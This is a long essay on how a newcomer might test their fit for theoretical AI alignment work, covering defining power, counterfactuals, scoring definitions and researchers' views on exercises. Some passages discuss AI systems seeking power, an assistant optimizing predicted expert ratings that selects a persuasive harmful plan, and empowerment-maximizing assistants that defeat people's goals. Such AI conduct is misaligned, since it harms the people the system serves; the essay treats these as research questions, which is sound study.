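Objections to the statement also belong in the notes. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. That player should always show heads if the opponent shows heads slightly more than half the time, and always tails if the opponent shows heads slightly less than half the time. No continuous policy can make this jump, so, as one commenter pointed out, Garrabrant's agents can't play the game perfectly. Someone who noticed this in the first ten hours would have shown some of the judgement that proof exercises mostly don't test.

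### Alice, Bob and lack of progress

People who attempt a hard problem usually have less to show than people who attempt an easy one. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth imagines two newcomers from similar computer science programmes. Alice spends a few months on ELK. She learns much more about why it is hard, correctly realizes that she has no traction on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has not helped with any of the problems likely to matter most, and the same selection across the field leaves most people working on easy problems.

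If Alice and Bob had swapped problems, Alice might have gotten the toy results. Lack of progress therefore means little until the solver knows how other people did on the same problem. Garrabrant thanks 11 people for conversations about the converse Lawvere problem and still posted it as open, so a newcomer who hasn't solved it after 50 hours has learned very little about their ability. They would learn more from failing to find the division of money in the shoe exercise after several attempts.

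Wentworth takes Alice's lack of traction more seriously than this. The post recommends recruiting people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, because in Wentworth's experience physicists tend to see ways to start on problems that leave most newcomers stuck. Wentworth has also tried training people, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If that is right, an attempt that produces nothing is some evidence about a person's present fit, and it makes sense to learn more before trying again.

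Another imagined newcomer, Carol, notices that in ELK, tampering with the sensors can make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensor readings, sees no way to begin within the first few seconds, and goes back to easier problems. Wentworth calls this flinching away and thinks people justify it afterwards. Carol and Alice might both finish a trial with no solution, but Alice could explain what she tried and why it failed. A reader could see the difference in the schedule's half-page notes, provided the solver records how long they spent on the hardest part.

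Two of the post's three later reviewers were hostile. One argued that much of what Wentworth criticizes is correct prioritization, since it makes sense to work on problems where progress is possible. This reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor, though a few people do good work anyway, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a research training programme. The other objected to the post's armchair psychology about people who disagree with Wentworth, and found recruiting smarter people an uninteresting solution. The third, more favourable reviewer found the post's account of flinching insightful, but believed that people with good enough research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

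If the reviewer who defends tractability is right, Bob's choice of problem may show good judgement. We can't tell from the story, because Wentworth assumes that Bob's problem is the unimportant one and explicitly declines to argue for this in the post. Someone in the middle of a trial is rarely so sure whether their own problem is important.

They can, however, write a paragraph on what their easier result would change for someone working on the harder problem, and ask their reader whether it is convincing. This is easy for the steepness argument, which gives the next person a reason to skip intervals and lines and look for a much stranger space. If Bob and his reader can't write anything similar about his toy results, his steady progress is weak evidence that he would do well on the problems Alice attempted.

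## Practising the step from an informal idea to a definition

Small examples are enough to practise this step, and the toy universe in Soares's guide is a good first one. Nearly everyone agrees that its agent should have picked Three instead of Two, but it is surprisingly hard to say what that means.

### A program that never picks Three

The universe program uses two lookup tables. One, the agent's map, gives an action for each outcome the agent might want. The other, the "territory", gives the real result of each action.

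| Outcome wanted | Action in the agent's map | Real result of that action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One | Low |
| High | Two | Medium |
| Medium | Three | High |

On every run, the agent looks up High in its map, gets Two, and ends up with Medium. To say what would have happened with Three, we need a rule for constructing a run that never occurs.

One possible rule is to edit the program so that the agent picks Three, but several edits do this. We could overwrite the call to the agent, which goes wrong when a predictor runs the same code. We could correct the agent's map. Or we could leave the map alone and have the agent look up Medium, for which the faulty map gives Three. All of these edits produce High. Suppose the universe also contains an inspector, who reads the agent's code and confiscates the payoff unless the agent is looking up High. Correcting the map still earns the high payoff,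 but changing what the agent looks up earns nothing, and the phrase "if it had picked Three" doesn't specify which edit to make.

Using conditional probability, we would edit nothing and average the outcomes over only the cases in which the agent picks Three. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains why this fails. In a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to any action the agent doesn't take, so there are no cases to average over. Adding randomness supplies some cases, but their average can be misleading. Suppose a stray particle makes the computer return Three once in a billion runs, and usually wrecks the payoff mechanism too. Most runs with Three then end badly because of the particle, not because the agent picked Three.

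Ordinary logic has a different problem. It counts an "if … then" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false. The agent never returns Three, so "if it returns Three, the outcome is High" and "if it returns Three, the outcome is Low" are both true. This can mislead an agent that chooses by proving such statements about itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10. By Löb's theorem, the agent may be able to prove that it would end up with nothing if it took the $10. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true.

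Someone looking at the program from outside can easily find the right answer by plugging in a different agent and running everything again. *Embedded Agency* points out that the agent can't do this from inside, and it can't observe how the world depends on its choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a definition for agents whose choices may be related to each other. Under this definition, an agent that considers an action it would never take concludes that it must be in a different universe from the real one. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the definition needs assumptions about how the agents are related, and people can disagree about those.

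A beginner can practise on this problem without solving it. They can write down one precise meaning for "would have", check that it gives High for Soares's program, and look for a second program where it gives a silly answer. An hour is enough for a first attempt.

### Wentworth's workshops

In 2022 John Wentworth ran workshops for newcomers at MATS, a research training programme. One participant published a day-by-day account of a later round, in which the group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour a day, and spent the fourth week on theory.

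On the first day of that week, groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define an agent's boundary, roughly whatever separates the agent from its surroundings. The definition had to be precise, assume as little as possible, and serve the purposes people wanted the concept for. Everyone then took one group's definition and tried to sharpen it or find mistakes in it. That definition depended on the idea of control, so the next task was to define power. The participants also discussed what would go wrong if someone relied heavily on their definition, and none of them thought they had found the right definition.

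Later that week, they looked for unfamiliar examples of a concept. They then worked out the type signature of their definitions, meaning what kind of thing each definition takes as input and what kind it returns. They also listed the degrees of freedom, meaning everything that could change without affecting whether the definition applies.

A simple definition of a boundary shows why these checks are useful. Suppose a group decides that the wall of a room is a boundary if, once we know the state of the wall, learning the state of the inside gives us no more information about the outside. The definition takes as input a division of the world into inside, wall and outside, along with the probabilities of their possible states, and its output is yes or no. So the group can use it to check a proposed boundary but not to find one. The definition doesn't restrict the size of the room, the material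 of the wall or even whether there is an agent inside, so the surface of a rock might qualify.

The definition also implies that if the wall has only eight possible states, the inside and the outside can share at most three bits of information, because the wall's state has to account for everything they share. That would be useful to know about an AI system in a sealed computer. But suppose someone leaves one copy of a newspaper in a sealed room and another outside. The two copies have the same text, and the wall's state doesn't account for it. By this definition, the wall is not a boundary, even though nothing can get through it. The group might repair the definition by considering only what changes after somebody seals the room.

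The theory week ended with a conjecture workshop, in which participants stated a claim informally and then tried to prove it using formal versions of the concepts. One participant found this exciting but could not quickly think of a suitable claim, and used one that didn't really make sense. Wentworth commented on the participant's account that this was probably the only workshop with a serious mistake in how it was run. A conjecture usually needs to assume some properties and derive others from them. Many participants came up with a definition but never suggested what followed from it, so they had no claim to prove. Wentworth thought the instructions should have stressed this much more, and that many of the exercises had needed more time.

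The mistake is easy to make because a definition looks like finished work, even though it can't be false in the way the claim about three bits could have been.

*MATS Models*, Wentworth's own description of the workshops, breaks the work into steps and uses a party as the example:

1. Tell a concrete story. A host wants ten people, who could all be doing different things, to be in one room on a particular night.
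2. Make a concrete claim about it. The invitations have to agree with each other, because the party fails if half of them give another time.
3. State a general version. A system that steers part of the world into a small set of states has to act consistently.
4. Name each thing in the general version, say what type of thing it is, and write the claim formally.
5. Vary whatever the formal claim leaves free, and check that the story allows the same variation.

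The last step catches definitions that are too strict. Someone might formalize "consistent" as "all the invitations are identical", but invitations to the same video call could say 7 p.m. for a guest in London and 8 p.m. for a guest in Paris. These are consistent in the story, so the definition should include them.

A partner asks for concrete examples and repeats back what they have understood, but doesn't suggest ideas, because a helpful suggestion can replace a vague idea with a different one before anybody notices. Wentworth credits Soares with the view that at most two people can do this work together, and that the second only helps the first to explain. In Wentworth's experience, nearly everyone in the partner's role asks for too few examples. Wentworth did not know whether the workshops had a lasting effect.

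### Defining power by counting outcomes

The participants' other task, defining power, is good practice because the first attempts need very little mathematics. Before writing a formula, it helps to choose a case where the answer seems clear. In one such case, a prisoner can't leave a cell but can paint its wall any of 16 colours, while a second person can't paint but can open or close the cell door. Most people would say the second person has more power, provided nobody outside can see the wall. If an accomplice could see it, the prisoner could use the colours to send 16 different messages, and the case would be less clear.

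Powerful people can make many different things happen, so a natural first definition of power counts the outcomes a person can choose between. Taking the base-2 logarithm of that count gives the answer in bits and lets independent choices add. The prisoner has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the person at the door has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who could do both would have 32 combinations, or 5 bits. The definition is precise, but it wrongly gives the prisoner more power than the person at the door.

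This is a simple form of a measure that researchers already use. *Empowerment* (2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information its actions could send to its sensors. When nothing is random, this equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. When outcomes are random, empowerment improves on counting them. Someone who rolls a 16-sided die can produce 16 outcomes but can't influence which one occurs, so their empowerment is zero.

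One could defend the measure by looking further ahead, but the answer then depends on how far ahead we look and whether we count final results or whole histories. After opening the door, a person might walk to any of a hundred places, which gives more than 6 bits if we count final results, while the prisoner still has 4. But if we count histories, a prisoner who can repaint the wall every day for 30 days has 120 bits.

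*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the problem extends beyond one odd example. In its version, a robot can either give a person a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person wants, or let the person reach any one of four goals. Either option lasts three steps. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or never reach one, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore give them the board and leave every goal out of reach. Adding more switches makes the gap as large as we like. This matters because several researchers have proposed AI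 assistants that maximize a person's empowerment or something close to it.

### Defining power by averaging over goals

Counting outcomes doesn't measure how much they matter to anyone. A second definition assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1 and defines a person's power as the average value of the best outcome available to them. This doesn't require knowing what the person wants.

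Suppose first that the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With n outcomes, the n values divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, which have the same length on average. The highest value is therefore n/(n + 1) on average. The prisoner's power is 16/17, or about 0.94, and the other person's is 2/3, so the prisoner still has more power.

But assigning independent values means treating beige and cream as no more alike than an open door and a closed one. Suppose instead that all 16 colours share one random value, because colour doesn't affect anything the person wants. The prisoner then gets 1/2 on average and the person at the door still gets 2/3, so the same formula now puts them in the opposite order.

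The hard judgement now lies in choosing the goals rather than the formula. We also chose the shared value after deciding who ought to win, and with that much freedom we could have produced almost any ranking. We need a reason for the choice that doesn't depend on this example, such as evidence about what people in cells care about, and the choice then has to work in other cases.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a more general version for agents that act over many steps. Its first author is the same Alex Turner who worked through the MIRI guide. They define the POWER of a state s as

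POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a random assignment of rewards to states. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If the agent can move from s to any of n states and stay there, V(s) is R(s) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the best of the n rewards. POWER is then the average of that best reward, which for independent uniform rewards is n/(n + 1), as before.

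Turner and colleagues point out that a state's POWER depends on the probability distribution over rewards. So they consider every version of a distribution that results from swapping which states get which rewards. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, whatever the starting distribution, it has more POWER than the other in at least as many versions as it has less.

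We can try this with the 16 colours and the two door positions, starting from the distribution in which all the colours share a value. Two of the 18 outcomes have a value of their own, and there are 153 ways to choose which two:

| Outcomes with their own value | Versions | Prisoner | Person at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both door positions | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One colour and one door position | 32 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
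| Two colours | 120 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The prisoner wins by 120 to 1, with 32 ties. The one version that favours the person at the door is the one we thought realistic, but it gets no more weight than the others. Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. Their method also makes more sense for their own purpose, which is to work out what an AI system with unknown goals would tend to do. Someone deciding whether a prisoner has been treated fairly knows much more about the goals involved and should use that knowledge.

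Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no complete ranking of situations made without information about goals can predict which of two situations an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. For example, suppose an agent has two options that affect the chances of ten possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4 and gives each of the others a chance of 1/12. An agent that considers one outcome worthless and the rest perfect prefers the first option, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 11/12. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and the rest worthless prefers the second option, which is worth 1/4 to it, while the first is worth 1/9. Which option agents tend to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more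 common.

### Scoring an attempt

Attempts at a definition rarely succeed completely, so someone testing their fit needs a way to tell a good failure from a poor one. Four things seem worth scoring: clear cases, counterexamples, consequences, and whether someone else can use the definition.

The solver should write down five or six clear cases before looking for a formula, or they will be tempted to drop any that don't fit it. For power, these might include the prisoner, the die-roller, and the same person before and after losing all their money. An unclear case is also worth including, such as a monarch who could legally refuse to sign laws but never does, because a good definition may help to settle it.

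Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show a more demanding way to commit in advance. They list general requirements for a measure of human power and prove what kind of formula meets them. For example, adding a goal that a person can't reach should not change their power, and the powers from two independent situations should add up. A choice between two certain outcomes should also count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The requirements imply that a person's power, in bits, is log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all their possible goals. C is the person's capability of attaining a goal, roughly the chance they would attain it if they tried, and ζ is a number above 1.

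If a person can be certain of attaining any one of k goals, the formula gives log₂ k bits. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, a 50% chance at each of four goals counts the same as certainty of one. Someone who dislikes this result can look for the requirement they disagree with. But the requirements determine only the form of the formula, not which goals to include, so if the list of possible goals includes all 16 colours separately, the prisoner has 4 bits again.

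Finding a counterexample to one's own definition deserves credit, and repairing the definition deserves more. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to their own definition, POWER. Some choice of lottery ticket wins the jackpot, so under POWER a buyer counts as able to win it, even with no idea which ticket to choose. In their repaired version, the agent uses the best strategy it knows about, which need not be the best one that exists. This is a good repair because it handles every case of that kind, whereas adding "except for lotteries" would handle only one and deserve no credit.

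A repaired definition can also fail in new ways. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a quantity they call goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The useless switches score zero, because what happens on the board is unrelated to the person's goals. Now suppose a machine has two buttons for two goals. Each button works 90% of the time, and otherwise the same fault occurs whichever button the person pressed. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires, the person never gets what they want, but the score is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well.

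Many of Wentworth's participants missed the criterion that something should follow from the definition. A solver should state at least one claim that could have been false, and then try to prove it. Tarsney proposes four definitions of power and proves something about each. In the simplest, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more, where an option is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. It follows that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

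The result may seem trivial. Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that some definitions make power useful by definition. Tarsney admits that the proof is fairly elementary, but points out that the result also implies that agents may take risks to gain power. With some idealization, the result also covers survival and gathering information, since a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, and an informed one can still ignore what it has learned. I think Tarsney's reply is fair, although a beginner's claim deserves less credit if it only restates the definition.

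Claims that turn out to be false are also useful. Turner and colleagues prove that an action can lead to more POWER than another without being the best action for more goals. Their numbers fit a one-way row of three rooms, where an agent can stay in any room or move forward. Entering at the first room gives access to all three and a POWER of 3/4, while entering at the second gives access to two and a POWER of 2/3. But for two thirds of goals, the best room is the second or third, and entering at the second gets the agent there sooner. A solver who made the natural guess that the action with more POWER is best for more goals, and then found this example, would deserve full marks for consequences.

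To test whether someone else can use the definition, the solver gives it to a friend in writing, along with three new cases and no explanation. If the friend's answers differ from the solver's, the definition probably depends on something the solver forgot to write down. Published definitions get a similar test when other researchers adopt them. Turner and colleagues had used the idea of swapping values between outcomes, and Tarsney uses it in a more general setting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopted Heitzig and Potham's measure within three months and dropped a condition that got in the way of their proof. The second example is weaker evidence because Heitzig is an author of both papers.

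A definition can pass all these tests and still not help answer the question people wanted it for. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that theorems like those of Turner and colleagues prove too weak a claim to support the argument that power-seeking AI systems threaten humanity. Turner and colleagues themselves say that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. So before starting, the solver should write one sentence about what the definition is for, and give it to the friend along with the cases.

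A rough scale is good enough:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | Gets one wrong, and the solver doesn't notice | Gets one wrong, and the solver says so | Gets all of them right |
| Counterexamples | The solver looks for none | The solver finds one, or explains a serious search that found none | The solver finds one and makes a general repair |
| Consequences | Only a definition | A claim that could have been false | A proof or a refutation of that claim |
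| Use by someone else | The friend can't apply it | The friend needs explanations | The friend applies it alone and gets the same answers |

Someone might define power by counting outcomes, notice that this gives the prisoner more power than the person at the door, and prove that the bits from independent choices add up. They would score 1, 1 and 2 on the first three rows, which is a good result for 90 minutes even though the definition is wrong. Someone who writes a page of elegant notation but never tries it on a case might score 0 on all three.

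The result of one attempt depends a lot on the concept, so the solver should try a different concept a few weeks later. Optimization is a good choice because Altair's list, which includes a bottle cap and a ball rolling down a hill, supplies examples that the solver didn't pick to suit their definition.

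## What alignment researchers say about exercises as a predictor

Several alignment researchers have published views on who can do theoretical work, and they seem to disagree badly. Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate three claims about skill at exercises. The skill could be necessary, meaning nobody without it does well at the research. It could be sufficient, meaning everybody with it does well. Or it could be informative, meaning someone's results on exercises should change our estimate of their chances of doing well.

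A test can be informative without being necessary or sufficient. In the invented example of 100 people reading the same book, finishing was neither, but it more than doubled the probability that a person was suitable. A necessary skill can also be almost uninformative. Every researcher has to be able to read, but so can every graduate, so reading ability wouldn't help anyone pick researchers from a group of graduates. Someone testing their own fit mainly needs to know how informative exercises are, although the researchers argue more about whether exercises are necessary or sufficient.

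### Technical depth and footholds

Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that roughly the skill of a physics postdoc is necessary to see where to start on the central problems. The qualification itself doesn't matter, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. But Wentworth thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, gives people less general technical skill than one in physics. On this account, the field recruited too many ordinary science and engineering students through university clubs, and most of them couldn't see where to start.

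Knowledge can help someone start on a problem, as domain theory did for one commenter on the converse Lawvere problem. A clever person who had never heard of it would probably not have thought of the spaces it supplies.

The evidence for a threshold as high as Wentworth's is weaker. It comes from Wentworth's impressions of who has a foothold, and Wentworth likes the way physicists approach problems. One reviewer read most of the post as a complaint that other alignment researchers don't share this taste. Physicists may see more footholds than other people, or they may see the kind Wentworth recognizes.

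Physics postdocs also have studied for many more years than undergraduates and have passed a series of difficult selections. Either difference could explain why Wentworth failed to replace years of study with short training, but the advice for a beginner depends on which one matters. A bad month with a textbook is a reason to keep learning if study makes the difference, and a reason to consider other work if talent does. A beginner's rate of improvement gives some idea of which explanation applies to them.

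### Fast and slow feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in point 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay on why advanced AI is likely to be lethal, that excelling in another field isn't enough to show that someone can do core alignment work. He thinks "geniuses" from fields where people quickly find out whether a result is good might not do equally great work without such feedback. They also chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And any particular genius probably can't do core alignment work, because that ability is rare.

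Talent can be very informative even if the argument from rarity is right. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the ability, and it is 50 times as common among outstanding mathematicians. Then only 1 in 200 outstanding mathematicians has it, but they are still a much better group to search than the general public. Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties. MIRI's revised *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, shortens this part and omits point 40.

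The argument about feedback is more relevant to exercises. Having ideas and checking them are different skills, and someone with a good way to check ideas can try many bad ones and discard them. Johannes Kepler spent years trying to relate the planets' orbits to musical harmonies and regular solids. He eventually found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, and could check this against Tycho Brahe's observations. Mars, for example, is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and its year is 1.881 Earth years. Both 1.524³ and 1.881² are about 3.54.

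In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Terence Tao*, host Dwarkesh Patel suggests that language models could try random relationships for years, as long as they had data like Brahe's to check them against. Tao answers that generating ideas has traditionally had the prestige in science, although a scientific problem involves many steps. No data like Brahe's exist for definitions of agency, so a person with plenty of ideas and poor judgement could do well on exercises with an answer key, then spend years on a bad definition.

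Mistakes in proof exercises are harder to notice than bugs in a program, but easier to settle than disagreements over a definition of power, which can go on for years. A broken program often fails as soon as someone runs it, while a wrong proof can look just like a right one, so the reader who left the N out of the learning theory bound would have had no warning. A competent friend could still find that mistake in ten minutes, and nobody would dispute it afterwards.

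A problem set tests whether someone can check their own ideas, provided they don't look at the answer too soon. They can measure this by recording their confidence in each proof before anyone else reads it. If they are 90% sure of each of ten proofs and four turn out to be wrong, they are overconfident in their own proofs, even though six correct proofs might be a respectable score.

Yudkowsky also describes a much harder test. In point 39 he values the ability to notice lethal difficulties without hearing someone else's arguments for them, and in point 41 he says that a core alignment researcher would be able to write the essay from scratch. One critic replied that no other field works this way, since nobody expects people to discover climate change themselves before they can help limit it. The critic seems right that the test is too strict a condition for useful work. Nobody who has read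 the essay can take the test, but a beginner can try a smaller version by reading a safety proposal, stopping before the discussion of its flaws, and writing down the flaws they can find.

### Questions that are on no list

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) recommends a great deal of this kind of practice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. After about a decade of work on the problem, Benson-Tilsen believes that the field has failed to state its problems well or to pick out the important ones, so newcomers can't learn from the literature what the problems are. If that is right, no published problem set can contain them.

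Benson-Tilsen suggests the Builder/Breaker game, the same back-and-forth of proposals and objections that the ELK report uses. A beginner breaks five proposals, does something else for a while, then comes up with one or two of their own and breaks those. Benson-Tilsen recommends doing this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He also recommends that the proposals be for a complete, useful and safe AGI, because people who study only components don't learn about "shell games", in which a proposal moves the difficulty to a part that nobody is looking at. After each failure, the beginner makes a claim about what any successful proposal must do, then tries to refute it.

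In a short invented game, the builder proposes an AI system that thinks of many plans, predicts how highly a panel of experts would rate each one, and carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. The breaker supposes that 1 plan in 100,000 is harmful but so persuasive that the experts would prefer it to any honest plan. In that case, a more thorough search makes the system more dangerous. If it considers ten plans, the chance that they include a harmful plan of this kind is about 0.01%. If it considers a million, they will include about ten, and the system will almost certainly choose one of them.

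The breaker then claims that no safe system can choose from a million plans by their ratings. The builder refutes this by having the system pick at random from the best-rated 1%, a method called quantilization. About ten of those 10,000 plans are harmful, so the chance of picking one is 0.1%. The breaker replies that a system that makes a thousand such choices has about a 63% chance of picking a harmful plan at least once.

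The players didn't get these claims from a textbook, which supports Benson-Tilsen's view that exercises leave something out. But someone who had worked through a probability text would find the game much easier. The breaker's first objection depends on seeing that something unlikely to happen with any one plan is likely to happen with at least one of a million plans. The learning theory proof used the same idea to go from one bad rule to N. So skill at exercises probably predicts skill at this game, at least for proposals that involve some mathematics.

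A test can predict how well someone will do work that it doesn't include. An eye test, for example, involves no flying, but it can show that someone shouldn't be a pilot. If no problem list includes the important questions, success with a list is not sufficient, but it could still be necessary or informative.

The game also has a weakness as a test, because a beginner may reject a good proposal for a bad reason, and there is no agreed standard to correct them. Beginners therefore need an experienced partner. Benson-Tilsen gives no evidence for the advice and reports having mentored people with "unknown success".

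In the comments, Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to reaching the Moon with ancient Greek technology. Most agent foundations work would be like "mathematicians screwing around", a healthy activity that leads to calculus but takes a very long time. Benson-Tilsen says this is basically a guess about method. If the guess is right, someone could be an excellent fit for agent foundations as people practise it now and still not be working on the most important problems, and a test of fit wouldn't reveal this.

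### A mathematician who liked stated problems

In 2022, a graduate student working on graph theory and computational complexity asked a forum *What are the coolest topics in AI safety* for a "hopelessly pure mathematician". They had taken a semester of machine learning and read about five safety papers, but none of it appealed to them. They cared about doing good, but could work well only on problems they found elegant.

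Someone suggested reading about corrigibility. The student found the idea interesting but said the mathematics felt almost like an afterthought. The other person, who was more comfortable with it, called it "pre-formal math" because the mathematical question was whether anyone could find definitions that captured the concept and were worth exploring. The student preferred to ask whether an algorithm of a certain speed exists for a given mathematical problem, and did not want to ask how to turn a real problem into mathematics, which AI safety seemed to involve a lot of.

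Even debate, the suggestion closest to the student's own field, required some choice about how to model the problem. In debate, AI systems argue in front of a judge. Researchers can model the judge as an efficient algorithm and prove which questions the method can settle. One person in the thread pointed out that a losing debater might gamble on a risky lie. In the usual model the judge is deterministic, so the same argument always gets the same verdict and the debater has nothing to gamble on. Researchers who want to study such lies have to choose a better model.

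The student would presumably do well on most of the exercises in the reading lists, and might enjoy them, so a problem set could encourage someone who would dislike much of the research. But this is only one person, reporting what they enjoyed rather than what they could do, and a handful of papers is a small sample. When researchers suggested more formal work, including logical induction and infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning under deep uncertainty), the student called the suggestions "a lot of solid 'maybe's".

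The two people in the corrigibility exchange described themselves using Timothy Gowers's distinction in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, the student as a problem solver and the other person as a theory builder. Problem solvers tend to think the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Theory builders mainly want to build and understand theories, and tend to think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better.

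Gowers's example of a theory builder is Michael Atiyah. When an interviewer asked how he selected a problem, Atiyah said he didn't work that way. He talked to people, thought about whatever made him curious, and followed up the questions that came up. Exercises give such a person nothing to follow up, so a theory builder might be able to do them and still find them dull. Boredom with exercises is therefore weaker evidence against fit than being unable to do them.

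Gowers describes people's priorities, which don't determine what they can do. A famous proof by Paul Erdős, the essay's example of a problem solver, shows how solving a problem can produce a general idea. Suppose we join every pair of 32 dots with a red or blue line, and want no group of ten dots to have all its lines the same colour. Designing such a colouring would be tedious. Erdős's method is to choose the colour of each line by tossing a coin. A group of ten dots has 45 lines, so the probability that they all match is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵. There are about 65 million groups of ten, so the average number of groups whose lines all match is about 0.000004. Since the average is below 1, at least one colouring has no such group.

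According to Gowers, people value the proof mainly for the principle they learned from it, which is that if the best examples of something seem to be spread out evenly, a random example is likely to be good. Mathematicians have since used this principle on many other problems. After finishing a chapter, a reader can practise finding such principles by writing down an idea that helped with several exercises but that the book never states, then trying it on a new problem. This lets a problem solver practise stating principles without giving up the kind of mathematics they like.

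One person who replied to the student predicted that alignment would gradually need fewer theory builders and more problem solvers, and suggested checking back now and then. The student, who had treated the decision as a yes or no, found this helpful. The prediction makes sense because a good definition creates problems for others to solve, as logical induction did. But Dovetail still describes almost all its ideas as pre-mathematical, so any shift in agent foundations has been slow.

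The prediction also assumed that people would solve the problems, but AI systems can now solve many stated problems. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports on Tao's July talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao asked the audience to assume that AI will soon perform a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and said that mathematicians then have to think about their goals and values. As alignment theory matures, it may have many more stated problems without many more jobs for people who only want to solve them.

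### Rigour and what comes after it

Someone in the student's thread also mentioned Tao's three stages of mathematical education, which *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) discusses. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn from examples, pictures and rough arguments. In the rigorous stage, they learn to define terms precisely and prove their claims. In the post-rigorous stage, ideally reached by the end of graduate school, they rely on intuition again but can turn it into a proof when necessary.

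Banach's theorem illustrates all three stages. A pre-rigorous student might say that if a function keeps bringing points closer together, repeating it must lead to a fixed point. A rigorous student learns that this is false, with x + 1/x as a counterexample. A post-rigorous mathematician can still say "it pulls everything together, so it settles", but also knows that each step must shrink distances by at least a fixed proportion, and can check whether this holds in a new case.

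Proof exercises mostly belong to what Tao calls the rigorous stage. Pre-formal questions look like a return to the pre-rigorous stage, because people discuss them in ordinary language with rough examples. A beginner's vague idea about agents can look the same on paper as an experienced researcher's. A friend can tell them apart by asking for one precise version of the idea and a case where that version would fail. This difference helps explain how exercises could be necessary but not sufficient. People need practice with rigour to find out which of their intuitions are wrong, but Tao warns that some then abandon intuition altogether and get stuck at the rigorous stage. They could do very well on a problem set and still have little idea where a definition should come from.

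*A Tale of Two Rigours* criticizes universities for teaching the last stage mainly by pairing students with mentors and "hoping that something rubs off". It recommends two books that try to teach it more directly, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers*. Lakatos's book follows an imaginary class discussing the claim that, for every polyhedron, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. The class has to decide whether the claim is false or the hollow cube is not really a polyhedron. Altair's bottle cap raises the same difficulty for definitions of optimization. A beginner could stop reading after each counterexample and write down what they would change, which tests more of the judgement needed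 for theoretical work than another chapter of proofs would.

### The link with mathematical ability

The view most relevant to how informative exercises are comes from a 2022 forum debate over whether to pay Terence Tao and other top mathematicians to work on alignment. One participant thought that mathematical ability was not what the field lacked most, and that the people with interesting ideas tended to be curious about philosophy and other big questions and good at applying what they knew to unfamiliar subjects. The participant accepted that alignment skill correlates with mathematical ability, and objected only that people overestimate the correlation.

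A correlation can be useful and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose skill at mathematics and skill at alignment research both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, a number chosen only for illustration. Only about 13% of the people in the top 1% for mathematics would also be in the top 1% for alignment, though that is 13 times the normal rate. More than nine in ten of the top alignment researchers would be above average at mathematics. With these numbers, being poor at mathematics would count heavily against someone, but their fit for alignment would still be quite uncertain if they were brilliant at it.

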